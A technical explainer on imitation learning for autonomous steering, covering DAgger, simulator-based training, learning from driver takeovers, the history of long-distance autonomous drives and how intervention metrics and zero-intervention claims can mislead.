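*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derives a limit on the harm that drift can do. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates this limit and proposes a better training method.

Their analysis divides a drive into T steps, one for each steering decision, and gives each step a cost between 0 and 1. For lane-keeping, the cost could be 1 when the car is outside its lane and 0 when it is inside, so that the total cost is the number of steps spent outside the lane. Let e be the probability that the network chooses a different action from the expert driver, averaged over the situations that the expert gets into. If J* is the expert's total cost and J is the network's, then

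J ≤ J* + e·T²

The T² arises because the network has T opportunities to make its first mistake, each with a probability of at most about e, and at most T steps remain after it. The first mistake may put the network in a situation that the training data never covered, where nothing limits its errors, so it could err at every remaining step.

Suppose T is 600, which is one minute at ten decisions a second, and e is 0.0001. If the expert never leaves the lane, the network spends at most 0.0001 × 600² = 36 steps, or 3.6 seconds, outside it on average. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the limit would be 0.0001 × 600 = 0.06 steps. Doubling the length of the drive raises the first limit to 144 steps and the second to only 0.12.

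These are averages over many drives. With these numbers, about 94 drives in 100 would contain no mistake. In the other six, a car that never recovered would spend about half of the minute outside its lane. Averaged over all 100 drives, that is about 18 steps outside the lane per drive, half of the theoretical limit.

The method that Ross and colleagues proposed is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. A network first trains on the expert's driving. It then drives, and the program records the situations it gets into, including those caused by its own errors. The expert provides the correct action for each situation, the program adds these examples to all the earlier ones, and the network trains again. After several rounds, the training set covers the places where the network actually ends up. The limit becomes

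J ≤ J* + u·T·e_N + a constant

e_N is the lowest error rate that any one network of the chosen type could achieve across the situations from all the rounds, and u is the largest extra penalty that one wrong action can cause if the expert drives from then on. The figure of 0.06 assumes that u is 1 and that e_N is also 0.0001, and it leaves out the constant. If the expert needs ten steps to bring the car back into its lane, u is about 10 and the figure rises to 0.6. On a mountain road where one wrong turn sends the car over the edge, u could be close to T, and DAgger's guarantee would be no better than plain imitation's.

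Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track floating in space, where a kart that drifts too far falls off. Plain imitation did not improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were nearly identical. With DAgger, which added one lap per round, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the imitating program often got stuck against obstacles. The expert had always jumped from further back, so the data had no examples of getting away from an obstacle at close range.

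DAgger is safe in a game, where a fall harms no one, but on a public road it would require a half-trained network to make its mistakes in traffic. Meanwhile, a person would have to work out the right steering for a car that did not respond to their steering. ALVINN's shifted images avoid this danger, but they cover only the errors that the programmer thought of.

Later theory has clarified when growth with T² can be avoided. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that, with a different measure of training error, the gap between the performance of plain imitation and that of the expert can grow only in proportion to T. The error is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the expert's action. This is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 but 4.6 when p is 0.01, so training heavily penalises a network that nearly rules out the expert's action. The result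 requires that the same network makes the decision at every step, which is normal in driving. It also assumes that the network could in principle match the expert exactly, and that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Human drivers vary in what they do, and Foster and colleagues prove that growth with T² can be unavoidable when the expert's behaviour varies.

Steering causes a further difficulty because it is continuous. A network can choose exactly the same button as an expert, but it will almost never output exactly the same steering angle, so its error is a matter of degree. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that this error can grow exponentially, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. For example, if an error of 1 cm grew by 5 per cent at every step, it would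 exceed 1.3 metres after 100 steps. Their proof uses specially constructed systems and applies to networks whose output is a smooth, fixed function of the current situation, so it doesn't mean that every car will behave this way. In an experiment by Foster and colleagues with a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous actions, performance did not get worse over longer tasks.

Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain imitation avoids this growth if the expert's data are spread widely enough. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, spread the data by adding random noise to the expert's actions during recording. The noise keeps pushing the expert off course, and the recording captures the corrections. Under the conditions of their proof, this prevents exponential growth without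 going back to the expert for more answers, which DAgger requires. In a test with a simulated running robot, it worked about as well as more complicated methods that use repeated rounds. These results support the approach that Pomerleau and NVIDIA had taken for practical reasons, although their corrections came from geometry rather than a driver's real response.

### How PilotNet exploited its simulator

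NVIDIA also used image warping to test PilotNet. Its simulator replays a recorded drive but lets the network steer. If the simulated car moves 30 cm to the right of the recorded path, the software warps the next image to show the road from that position. Until 2019, simulator results matched those on the road. Then the mean distance between failures (distance driven per necessary intervention) kept rising in the simulator while the real car became less stable.

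The first clue came from tests that accidentally included recordings of lane changes. Networks trained only to stay in their lane followed the human driver into the next lane perfectly.

The team traced the problem to the warping, which treats everything below the horizon as flat ground. This distorts upright objects such as lamp posts, and the distortion depends on how far the simulated car is from the recorded path and on which side. A network could follow the human driver's path by steering to reduce the distortion, without using the lane markings. Training had encouraged this, because the training images had the same distortions and the correct answer was the human driver's path. Real camera images don't have these distortions, so on the road the network lost a cue it had learned to depend on.

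In 2016 the group wrote that the distortions were not a big problem for training. By 2020, Bojarski and colleagues had reported that the network exploited them even in artificial images of a completely flat world, where it must have used traces too faint for people to see. They also blamed their own development method, because repeatedly adjusting the network and its training data to raise the simulator score favoured the networks that exploited the distortions most.

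To measure the effect, the team recorded the same New Jersey motorway twice, once with the driver keeping to the left of the lane and once with the driver keeping to the right of the same lane. A network that follows the road should take the same line in both simulations. A network that follows the distortions should move left in the first and right in the second. The score is

½ × | (y_L − y_avg) / h_L + (y_R − y_avg) / h_R | × 100%

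Here y_L and y_R are the network's average distances from the lane centre in the two simulations, y_avg is their average, and h_L and h_R are the human driver's distances. Left is positive and right is negative. Suppose the human drove 0.6 metres left of the centre and then 0.6 metres right of it, while the network drove 0.5 metres left and then 0.1 metres right. The network's average position is 0.2 metres left, so it moved 0.3 metres from this average each time, half as far as the human, and it scores 50 per cent. Subtracting the average removes any penalty for always driving a little too far left.

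Networks trained on human paths often scored above 50 per cent. Changing the training target from the human path to the lane centre brought scores below 5 per cent, and the retrained networks drove very well on the road. The change worked because human drivers wander to either side of the centre, so the distance from the human's path no longer revealed the distance from the correct one. A low score rules out only reliance on the distortions, and a network without that fault could still drive badly.

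### Practice in learned simulators

comma.ai ran into a similar problem. Goff and colleagues wanted openpilot's steering network to train on the results of its own actions, as in DAgger, but without doing so on real roads. They built two simulators from recorded drives.

One method warps recorded images using an estimate of each point's distance instead of assuming flat ground. This reduces the distortion but does not remove it. The distance estimates contain errors, parts of the scene that were hidden from the camera have to be filled in, and reflections and headlights look wrong at night. The method generally works only within about 4 metres of the recorded position, and the other cars do not react to the simulated car. The remaining faults increase with distance from the recorded path, so a network can exploit them. To counter this, comma.ai added random noise during training to the numbers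 that pass from the image-processing network to the steering network. The noise limits these numbers to about 700 bits of information, which leaves less room for faint traces of the warping.

The other simulator is a world model, a network that generates the next video image from the previous ones and the car's new position. Santana and Hotz had already generated road video with a network at comma.ai in *Learning a Driving Simulator* (2016), but they left driving inside the generated video for later work. The standard version of the 2025 world model was trained on 400,000 one-minute recordings, about 6,700 hours of driving.

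The simulator also has to supply the correct action after the car has drifted, which no human driver demonstrated. comma.ai solves this by giving the world model one second of the real recording from a few seconds later. This clip shows where the human driver ended up, so the model can produce a path there from the simulated car's current position. The steering network then learns to match this path, so the world model acts as DAgger's expert.

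The team compared networks trained in both simulators with one trained by plain imitation. They ran the driving tests in MetaDrive, a separate simulator with computer-generated scenes.

| Training method | Returned to a good lane position | Completed lane change | Average path error on recorded drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| Image-warping simulator | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
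| World model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

The network trained by plain imitation predicted the human driver's path most accurately on recorded drives but drove by far the worst. On a recording, the car is always where the human put it, so the network never has to correct its own errors. Neither of the simulator-trained networks had trained in MetaDrive, so tricks like PilotNet's can't easily explain their results.

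comma.ai then gave both simulator-trained networks to a group of 500 openpilot users for about two months. The network from the image-warping simulator steered for 48 per cent of the distance and the one from the world model for 52 per cent. Both were therefore usable on real roads, but the small gap says little about which is better, since drivers decide when to switch the system on.

A world model can also work without generating full images. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) presents one that was trained on 450 hours of real driving and predicts a compressed description of the scene. To test recovery, the researchers delayed the controls by about a quarter of a second in a realistic simulator. A car at 100 km/h travels about 7 metres in that time. The network recovered well, though the published evidence is videos rather than scores.

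Reinforcement learning doesn't need a correct action for every step. The network tries different actions in a simulator and is rewarded, for example, for completing the route without a collision. Training makes the actions that lead to a higher reward more likely. This can produce recoveries that no human demonstrated, but it takes a lot of computation. *OPTED* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning typically takes orders of magnitude more practice than learning from correct answers, and that a network that drives from camera images needs a newly generated image at every step. *OPTED* keeps the long practice separate from the image generation by using a teacher that works without generated images. The camera-based network then learns from the teacher in the situations it gets into itself, as in DAgger.

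### Learning from takeovers

When a driver takes over from a steering system, the car records a situation that the network handled badly and the driver's response. Fleets of customer cars produce such recordings without any staged mistakes, but academic researchers have had little access to them. In *TakeAD*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated the takeovers, using a rule-based program in place of the human driver. The program had perfect information about the road and every vehicle on it. It ran alongside the network and took control for two seconds when it predicted a collision or when its steering differed too much from the network's.

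The network first learned by imitating Think2Drive, a program trained by reinforcement learning with direct access to the simulator's data. It then went through several rounds of training on takeovers, each with two stages. In the DAgger stage, it learned to imitate the expert's actions from a mix of takeover data and the original driving data. The next stage, preference optimisation, compared the expert's action with the one the network rated most likely. For example, if the network gave accelerating a 60 per cent probability and braking 20 per cent, but the expert braked, training raised the probability of braking relative to accelerating until braking became the most likely choice.

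The researchers tested the network on 220 difficult routes not used in training. Its success rate, the share of routes completed on time and without a violation, rose from 25 to 41 per cent. Its driving score, which combines progress with rule-keeping, rose from 61.8 to 71.4. After one round, the DAgger stage alone had raised the success rate to 30 per cent, preference optimisation alone to 33 per cent, and both together to 35 per cent. As in comma.ai's tests, better driving did not bring better prediction, and the average error on recorded drives rose slightly, from 0.87 to 0.91 metres.

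The gains levelled off after the fourth round. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the underlying network, which detected traffic lights as objects but did not recognise their colour. More takeovers could not teach it to respond to a colour it could not recognise. Even the improved network completed far fewer routes than the rule-based expert it learned from, which completed 83 per cent.

Human takeovers are harder to learn from. A driver may react late or overcorrect, and the recording doesn't include the reason. The main problem is timing. Suppose a car heads for a barrier at 100 km/h and the driver grabs the wheel one second before impact. The recording contains a violent swerve in the last 28 metres, but the useful lesson would have been a small correction much earlier. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) criticises earlier methods for training only on what happened after the takeover, which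 leaves the network with little safety margin. Its method uses language to train a model that handles both text and driving on the moments before the takeover as well. It also reconstructs the scene in simulation so the model can try other responses through reinforcement learning.

*Improving While Deployed* (November 2026) deals with late reactions more directly. Its method generates candidate paths by moving the driver's recorded correction earlier by various amounts and by varying the network's own plans. It then scores each candidate against what the car actually did, and replaces the original training target only if a candidate is clearly better. This matters because a driver may also take over for reasons unrelated to an error, such as a change of plan, and moving that correction earlier would teach the network to fix something that was not wrong. The paper also cites World Engine,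 which turns fleet recordings into simulated dangerous encounters for further training, and whose developers reported better results in road tests.

All these methods depend on the driver noticing the problem. If a car drifts towards the edge of its lane and returns by itself while the driver is looking elsewhere, the network has no takeover to learn from.

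## Long-distance drives and how the share of control is measured

Developers have judged how well a network drives by drivers' takeovers, although these are an imperfect measure. They usually add up the human's part of a long trip and publish the rest as a percentage. The trips differ in who worked the pedals, which stretches counted and, in several famous cases, whether a neural network was steering at all.

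### From ALVINN to RALPH

ALVINN eventually moved from its 20 mph van to army Humvees. *Defense and Civilian Applications of the ALVINN Robot Driving System* reports ALVINN's best results as speeds of up to 70 mph and distances of over 90 miles without human intervention. The two figures may not come from the same run.

Such runs depended on the road still looking like the training images. Time's *ON THE ROAD WITH ALVINN* describes a failure one morning on a Pennsylvania highway. At 88 km/h the Humvee lurched right across both lanes, then swung left onto the gravel shoulder and nearly into a ditch, before the graduate student Todd Jochem took back the wheel. According to Pomerleau's patent *System and method for estimating lateral position*, ALVINN typically needed about two minutes of retraining when the road's appearance changed. At 88 km/h a car covers almost 3 km in that time.

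Pomerleau decided to start again. Jochem recalls in Crowe's *Back to the Future* (2015) that Pomerleau got the idea for a replacement on a drive through a snowstorm in the Rocky Mountains. Between January and about April or May 1995, Pomerleau wrote a new program called RALPH (Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler). In July the two men took it across the United States in a 1990 Pontiac minivan. RALPH, which is not a neural network, did the steering, although accounts of the crossing sometimes credit ALVINN.

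RALPH steered the van for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego, or 98.2 per cent. Carnegie Mellon University's *Navlab 5* (2025) notes that the researchers handled the throttle and brake. They therefore made every decision to slow down for traffic, and none of these decisions lowered the percentage. Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) mentions newly paved roads without lane markings, low sun and shadows as reasons why the researchers had to take the wheel. Pomerleau had expected the program to work "better than 90 percent of the time".

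### How RALPH found the road

*RALPH* (Pomerleau, 1995) divides steering into three steps: sampling the image, determining the road's curvature, and determining how far the vehicle is from the lane centre. The patent describes each step in enough detail to follow one image through all three.

In the first step, the program uses only a trapezoid of the camera image, wide at the bottom and narrow at the top, which covers a strip of road of constant width. The strip extends as far as the vehicle will travel in 2.5 seconds, which is 67 metres at 60 mph. The program averages blocks of pixels, about 25 per block at the far end and up to 50 near the vehicle, into a grid of 30 rows and 32 columns. The grid is as coarse as the five-unit ALVINN's input, but it shows the road as if from above, so lane lines that converge in the camera image run parallel.

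On a straight road, anything that runs along the lane, such as a painted line, a trail of oil drops or a rut in the snow, is now vertical in the grid. On a bend it curves. To measure the curve, the program tries a turning radius r and slides each row sideways by the amount that would straighten a bend of that radius. A road of radius r shifts sideways by about x²/(2r) over a distance x, so with a radius of 914 metres (3,000 feet) the row for 67 metres ahead slides by about 2.5 metres. The program tries nine radii at a time: the one that worked best on the previous image and four on either side of it.

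For each guess, it then adds up the brightness in every column and calculates a score, which is the sum of the five largest jumps between neighbouring columns. Suppose a white line one column wide has a brightness of 1 and the asphalt 0. If the guess is right, the whole line falls into one column, which adds up to 30, while the columns beside it add up to 0, so the score is 30 + 30 = 60. If the guess is wrong and the line spreads evenly over six columns, each adds up to only 5, so the score is 5 + 5 = 10.

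The winning guess leaves one row of 32 totals that represents the road from left to right. In the third step, the program compares this row with a template, a similar row that shows how the road looks from the correct position in the lane. It slides the new row left and right in steps of, for example, one centimetre to find the best match. If the best match requires a shift of 2 cm to the right, the vehicle is 2 cm too far left. The curvature and this offset together determine the steering command.

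"Rapidly adapting" refers to the template. While the match is good, each new image replaces 1 per cent of the template, which lets it follow slow changes such as fading daylight. Half of the original remains after 69 images. This is too slow for sudden changes, such as a dark patch of shadow or new asphalt, so the program builds a second template from the far part of the image, perhaps the top third. Each new image replaces about 25 per cent of this second template, so only a tenth of the old pattern remains after eight images. When the vehicle reaches the new surface and the ordinary template stops matching, the program searches a library of stored templates and then tries the second template, which by then describes the road under the wheels. If nothing matches, the program keeps its current template.

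RALPH could thus adjust to a new surface while driving, whereas ALVINN needed a person to take the wheel and demonstrate. But driving changed only RALPH's stored pattern of brightness. Pomerleau wrote the rules for finding the curvature and the offset by hand, and they stayed fixed, so unlike ALVINN, RALPH did not learn to steer by imitating a driver.

### Munich to Odense, round Italy and San Francisco to New York

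In November 1995 Dickmanns' group in Munich took its car, VaMP, on a drive to Odense in Denmark. Dyna-Vision's *Long distance drive VaMP 1995* presents the drive as a response to the American crossing, in which computers had controlled only the steering. In VaMP, computers controlled both steering and speed for more than 1,600 km, at up to 180 km/h. They also carried out more than 400 lane changes, but the safety driver had to trigger each one because the system did not monitor the road behind the car. At the highest speed the safety driver also watched for obstacles far ahead.

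The German group's account gives uninterrupted distances rather than an overall percentage. Five stretches exceeded 100 km, and the longest was about 160 km. These figures are arguably more informative than RALPH's 98.2 per cent because they show how far the system could drive without help. VaMP's software tracked edges in black-and-white images with a method that engineers had designed, so it was not an end-to-end network either.

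ARGO, a Lancia saloon from the University of Parma, covered about 2,000 km on Italy's motorways in June 1998. Broggi, Bertozzi and Fascioli describe its software in *ARGO and the MilleMiglia in Automatico Tour*. The software found lane markings by looking for bright strips between darker ones, then steered towards the lane centre 1.5 seconds ahead. ARGO used no neural network and did not control the throttle or brake. The share of automatic driving ranged from 85.1 per cent on the Turin–Pavia stage to 95.4 per cent on the Rome–Florence stage.

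If those are shares of distance, they average 91 per cent over the seven stages. A leaflet from the ARGO Project gives a higher share, about 94 per cent, but it also puts the automatic distance at about 1,950 km out of about 2,000 km, which would be 97.5 per cent. The stage figures deserve the most trust because they come with the log they are based on.

The log also shows what made up the remaining 9 per cent. In one hour of the third stage, the car returned to manual driving four times. The system switched itself off and warned the driver twice, once in a pair of tunnels and once when another vehicle hid the lane markings after an overtaking manoeuvre. The driver switched it off at two sets of roadworks. Motorway exits hardly affected the percentage of automatic driving, because the driver only had to press a button to show whether to stay on the road, and automatic steering soon resumed.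 Broggi and colleagues say this is why the percentage was high although the longest unbroken stretch was only 54 km.

Delphi, a car-parts supplier, sent an Audi from San Francisco to New York in 2015. *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip* (Durbin, 2015) reports that the car drove itself 99 per cent of the time. The person at the wheel intervened once in a construction zone and once when the car would not move into a busy left lane to give room to police on the hard shoulder. If the human also drove about 1 per cent of the distance, that was some 34 miles, far more than those two interventions would account for. Much of the rest was probably city driving, because a Wired report, quoted by Press2ToContinue in *A Robo-Car Just Drove Across the Country*, says that the human took over when the car had to leave the highway for city streets.

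The Audi combined radar, cameras and laser sensors. The cameras detected lane markings, and radar served as a backup when bright sun or rain impaired them. This suggests a modular system rather than an end-to-end network. The car's software came from a Carnegie Mellon spin-off, so the two American crossings, 20 years apart, had related origins. Their headline figures were nearly the same, but the 2015 car also controlled its own speed.

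### NVIDIA's formula and the distance between failures

An end-to-end network reached the same range of percentages with PilotNet. In 2016 Bojarski and colleagues first tested each version in the simulator, on about 100 miles of recorded roads. Whenever the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the program counted an intervention and put the car back. They assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds, enough for a person to retake control, re-centre the car and restart the system. With n interventions in T seconds,

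autonomy = (1 − 6n / T) × 100%

Ten interventions in ten minutes therefore give 90 per cent. Turned round, the formula shows how often the human has to act for any given percentage:

| Autonomy | One intervention every | Distance between interventions at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 minute | 1.7 km |
| 98% | 5 minutes | 8.3 km |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 17 km |
| 99.9% | 1 hour 40 minutes | 167 km |
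| 99.97% | about 5 hours | about 500 km |

On real roads, the team measured the fraction of time the car steered itself. On a typical drive from the team's office in Holmdel, New Jersey, to nearby Atlantic Highlands, this was about 98 per cent. If interventions took six seconds there too, the driver would have had to act about once every five minutes. The measurement excluded lane changes and turns from one road to another, which the network could not perform. The car also drove 10 miles of the Garden State Parkway, a motorway, with no intervention.

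The score depends heavily on the six seconds per intervention. If each intervention took 15 seconds, a car that needed help every five minutes would score 95 per cent instead of 98 with the same steering. The score also depends on whether control is measured by time or distance. Suppose a system steers for 98 km of motorway at 100 km/h and a person then drives 2 km through a town at 20 km/h. The system has steered for 98 per cent of the distance but only 91 per cent of the time.

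By 2020 the group's most important measure was mean distance between failures (MDBF), the average distance driven per necessary intervention. Early versions of PilotNet managed about 10 km in the centre lane of the Parkway. The best version in 2020 averaged about 500 km on highways, according to Bojarski and colleagues, with one camera and no radar, lidar or maps. At 100 km/h, this fifty-fold improvement would raise the autonomy score only from 98.3 to 99.97 per cent, which could easily look like a minor refinement.

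The group's published figures for mean distance between failures (MDBF) over time come from its simulator, which networks had learned to exploit, so a road trip is stronger evidence. PilotNet steered from Holmdel to North Carolina and back, about 1,300 km with stretches of heavy rain and darkness, and needed one intervention on the highway. This count excludes places where highways split or merge, which present a different problem from following a lane.

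MDBF also depends on how a failure is defined. In the 2020 simulator, a failure occurred when any wheel touched the edge of the lane. A car 1.9 metres wide in a 3.7-metre lane reaches that point when it is 0.9 metres off centre, close to the one-metre limit of 2016. In a 3-metre lane, it does so at 0.55 metres. On the road, a failure occurred when the safety driver took control to avoid danger, so a nervous driver will record more failures than a calm one.

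Good average steering does not guarantee a long distance between failures. In simulation, PilotNet typically deviated from the lane centre by about 20 cm, compared with 34 cm for human drivers. However, a person still had to take over every few hundred kilometres.

### Coast to coast with openpilot and Tesla's FSD

Private owners have since turned crossing the United States into an informal competition, modelled on the Cannonball Run, an illegal road race of the 1970s. In April 2025 Jay and Gypsy Roberts drove a 2017 Toyota Prius from Darien, Connecticut, to Los Angeles in 38 hours with openpilot running on a $1,000 device. To measure how long they controlled the car themselves, they wrapped the steering wheel in conductive tape and wore conductive gloves, so that a timer ran whenever they touched it. Ismail (2025) reports in *A $1,000 Hands-Free Driving Gadget Drove an Old Prius* that they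 touched the wheel for a total of 19 minutes and 57 seconds, leaving openpilot in control for 99.1 per cent of the time.

On their 2024 crossing, the couple had touched the wheel for 39 minutes and 21 seconds. Jay Roberts attributes 10 to 15 minutes of the improvement to an extra fuel tank, which reduced six fuel stops to one. Each stop or change of driver had added two or three minutes at the wheel. By his estimate, then, more than half of the gain came from the tank and not from how well openpilot steered. The couple also set the cruise control to 91 mph, kept to the left lane, and changed lanes only when they had to, because openpilot needs a human action to change lanes. In ordinary use, openpilot drives a much smaller share, about half of the distance in comma.ai's test with 500 users.

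Alex Roy, an investor and former executive at a self-driving company, published a more detailed record of a Tesla crossing in December 2024. FSD version 12 drove for 98.52 per cent of the 2,833 miles. Roy, in *We Set The First Tesla FSD Cannonball Run Record*, also lists all 32 disengagements by cause:

| Cause | Number | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| Driver took over to charge the car | 21 | 135 |
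| Driver took over for safety | 7 | 405 |
| Driver took over because of a navigation error | 2 | 1,417 |
| System disengaged by itself | 2 | 1,417 |
| All causes | 32 | 89 |

The distance per disengagement is 89 miles, or 258 miles without the charging stops, or 405 miles if only safety takeovers count. The last figure is the most telling for judging the software, but safety takeovers hardly affect the percentage. If each of the seven lasted six seconds, they took up 42 seconds of nearly 40 hours of driving. Without them, the result would have been 98.55 per cent instead of 98.52.

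The same arithmetic applies to RALPH. If its crew took over for six seconds at a time at 60 mph, the 52 miles they steered included 520 takeovers, about one every five and a half miles of the drive. If they steered through a few long construction zones instead, there may have been only a handful. RALPH's share of the steering is 98.2 per cent in both cases, but in the first the crew could hardly have looked away from the road.

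A year later, Tesla owners began to report coast-to-coast drives with no interventions. David Moss drove a Model 3 from Los Angeles to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, in two days and 20 hours. CleanTechnica's *A Tesla Completes Coast-to-Coast Journey Driving Itself the Whole Way* (2026) gives the distance as 2,732.4 miles, based on Moss's report. Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) calls the trip one of the first verified drives of its kind and says the car handled every turn and charging stop.

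Roy's team then drove 3,081 miles from the Los Angeles area to New York in January 2026, partly through snow, with FSD version 14. *A Tesla Actually Drove Itself from Los Angeles to New York* (Hurd, 2026) reports that the trip took 58 hours and 22 minutes, including more than ten hours of charging, and that two cameras recorded all of it. Roy disengaged the system once by accidentally touching the wheel, and did not count this as an intervention. Leaving it out of an MDBF calculation is reasonable, because the system had done nothing to require it.

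In May another team reported a drive in the opposite direction without interventions. Tesla North's *Tesla’s FSD Just Set a New Cannonball Run Record* (2026) gives 2,833 miles in just under 50 hours. EVXL's *Tesla FSD v14.3.2 Cannonball Claim Cuts Roy’s Zero-Intervention Record By Eight Hours* (2026) cautioned that the telemetry and full video had not yet been released. It also noted that comparing the two drives reveals little about which team did better, because the new one took place in spring with newer software, while Roy's car had met ice and slush.

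The systems behind these drives automated different things, and the published results use different units:

| Drive | End-to-end network? | Who controlled speed | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RALPH, 1995 | No | Crew | 98.2% of distance |
| VaMP, 1995 | No | System | Longest unbroken stretch about 160 km |
| ARGO, 1998 | No | Driver | 85–95%, depending on the stage |
| Delphi, 2015 | Probably not | System | 99% of time |
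| PilotNet, 2020 | Yes | Not part of PilotNet | One intervention in 1,300 km, without splits and merges |
| FSD, 2024 | Yes | System | 98.52%, with 32 disengagements |
| openpilot, 2025 | Yes, for steering | System | Hands off the wheel for 99.1% of time |
| FSD, January 2026 | Yes | System | No interventions in 3,081 miles |

Between 1995 and 2025, the reported share of control rose by only about one percentage point, but the system's task grew far more. In 2026, FSD also chose lanes, took exits and drove through towns to the chargers. Earlier crews had done these things themselves or left them out of the count. Drivers still had to supervise FSD throughout.

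### What a drive without interventions proves

MDBF breaks down when nothing goes wrong, because dividing 3,081 miles by zero gives no answer. Statistics can still set a limit. Suppose a system needs help once every M miles on average, and is equally likely to need it at any point. The probability that it covers D miles without needing help is then

P = e^(−D/M)

If M were 500 miles, the probability of Roy's clean run of 3,081 miles would be only 0.2 per cent. If M were 1,027 miles, it would be e^(−3), or 5 per cent. This is the usual cut-off, and it gives the rule of three, by which one can be 95 per cent confident after D miles without a failure that the failure rate is no higher than 3/D. For 3,081 miles, the limit is about one failure per 1,000 miles.

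The true rate could be much lower, but this drive is too short to establish that. To show with the same confidence that a system needs help less than once per 100,000 miles, testers would need 300,000 miles without an intervention, or about 97 such crossings in a row. A single failure raises the limit by changing the 3 in the rule to about 4.7, so PilotNet's 1,300 km with one intervention rules out only an MDBF below about 275 km. That result is compatible with the group's average of 500 km, but also with a considerably worse one.

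The rule assumes that nobody selected the drive for its good result, which is hard to accept for the coast-to-coast runs. Roy's team had tested one version of FSD after another, and January's run was its first without an intervention. According to Supercar Blondie's *A Tesla just drove itself from LA to New York*, an attempt in February 2025 was also on course for 100 per cent until severe weather cut it short. Failures of older software do not count against version 14, but abandoning a drive in bad weather removes the miles on which the system was most likely to fail.

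Selection among owners could be even stronger. If 100 of them attempt the crossing with a system that needs help every 1,000 miles on average, each has a 4.6 per cent chance of a clean run. Four or five will probably succeed, and the chance that at least one does is 99 per cent. Those who succeed have a record to announce, while the others have little reason to report their trips. Nobody can correct for this selection because nobody knows how many people tried.

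Moss's longer streak has a similar problem. Teslarati reported, from a community tracker and a database of FSD drives, that his car had driven its last 10,638.8 miles entirely on FSD. A streak by definition begins after the last interruption, and this one attracted attention because it was unusually long, so it would be misleading to apply the rule of three and put the limit at one failure per 3,500 miles. A fair failure rate would divide by all the miles that all the owners on the tracker drove with the same software.

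Zero interventions may not mean that none was needed. On Roy's January trip, the team left one member at a rest stop in Pennsylvania, and the others made a 90-minute detour to collect him rather than disengage FSD. People who will do that may also sit through a hesitant merge or a wrong turn that would make an ordinary driver take the wheel. In the 2024 run, the drivers let one of three navigation errors play out, so it was not counted as a disengagement. A record attempt gives even a careful team an incentive not to intervene. Roy himself criticises developers who gave test drivers the same incentive, because it inflates the results and can end in disaster.

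The clean crossings are still impressive. Several teams reported them within five months, on different routes and in different seasons, whereas the 2024 run needed seven takeovers for safety alone. If version 14 had failed as often as version 12 did on that trip, once per 405 miles, a clean run of 3,081 miles would have had a probability of about 1 in 2,000. Selection is unlikely to fully explain such an improbable result, so the software almost certainly improved. Measuring how far it has improved beyond one failure per 1,000 miles would require much larger samples.

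### Figures from whole fleets

Counting every mile a fleet drives prevents a company from reporting only its best trips. California's 2016 reports on test cars, summarised by Fleet Management Weekly, used this method. Waymo's cars drove 636,000 miles with 124 disengagements, or one per 5,100 miles. Nissan's cars needed human intervention once every 247 miles, compared with once every 14 miles the year before. These figures could not be used to rank the companies, because test conditions differed. Waymo drove mostly on quiet suburban streets around Mountain View, while its rival Cruise tested in San Francisco. Many of Waymo's disengagements also followed a technical discrepancy, such as a slight mismatch between camera and lidar data, rather than a visible driving error.

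The measure no longer applies to Waymo's present service, because there is no driver in the car to take over. For Tesla's early robotaxis, DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes an estimate of one crash per 57,000 miles, over roughly 800,000 miles up to mid-January 2026, all with a safety monitor who could stop the car. The estimate covers only failures that the monitors did not prevent. It leaves out the times they stepped in successfully, so the distance per intervention may have been far shorter.

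Even a complete count of interventions can mislead if it combines different kinds of road. Suppose a car drives 900 km on motorways with one intervention and 100 km in towns with nine. Its overall MDBF is 100 km, but the figure is 900 km on motorways and only about 11 km in towns. A driver who used the average to decide how closely to watch the road would be more vigilant than necessary on the motorway and not nearly vigilant enough in town.

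## Why exits, forks and junctions are harder than lane-keeping

Pomerleau reported that ALVINN's early test runs covered up to half a mile and stopped at the end of the road or at a difficult intersection. Later networks drove much further but still performed poorly in the same places. Where a road divides, more than one steering command is correct, and nothing in the image shows which one leads to the destination. An exit ramp covers only a few pixels when the car should start preparing for it. Junctions add crossing traffic, signals and rules of priority, which a network does not need to handle when following a lane. Most remedies deal with only one of these problems.

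### The average of two correct answers

Suppose a network trains on recordings of drivers approaching a motorway exit. Half of them carry straight on, and half take the exit, which curves away with a radius of 400 metres. Until the paths separate, the images look the same. In terms of curvature (1/r), the correct answer is 0 for the drivers who carry on and 0.0025 for those who leave. If the network outputs c, its average squared error is

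½(c − 0)² + ½(c − 0.0025)²

This is smallest when c = 0.00125, a curve with a radius of 800 metres. After travelling x metres along a curve of radius r, a car has moved sideways by about x²/(2r), as in RALPH's calculation. After 60 metres, a car taking the exit has therefore moved 4.5 metres sideways, while a car staying on the motorway has not moved sideways. The network's car is 2.25 metres from the lane centre, on neither path, and is heading for the gore area, the painted triangle between the main road and the exit lane.

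More recordings of the same exit would not help, because the average has half the squared error of either correct answer. Training therefore moves the network towards a path that no driver took. An uneven split between drivers who stay and drivers who leave reduces the problem but does not remove it. If only one driver in ten leaves, the average is a curve with a radius of 4,000 metres, which pulls the car 45 cm towards the exit over 60 metres.

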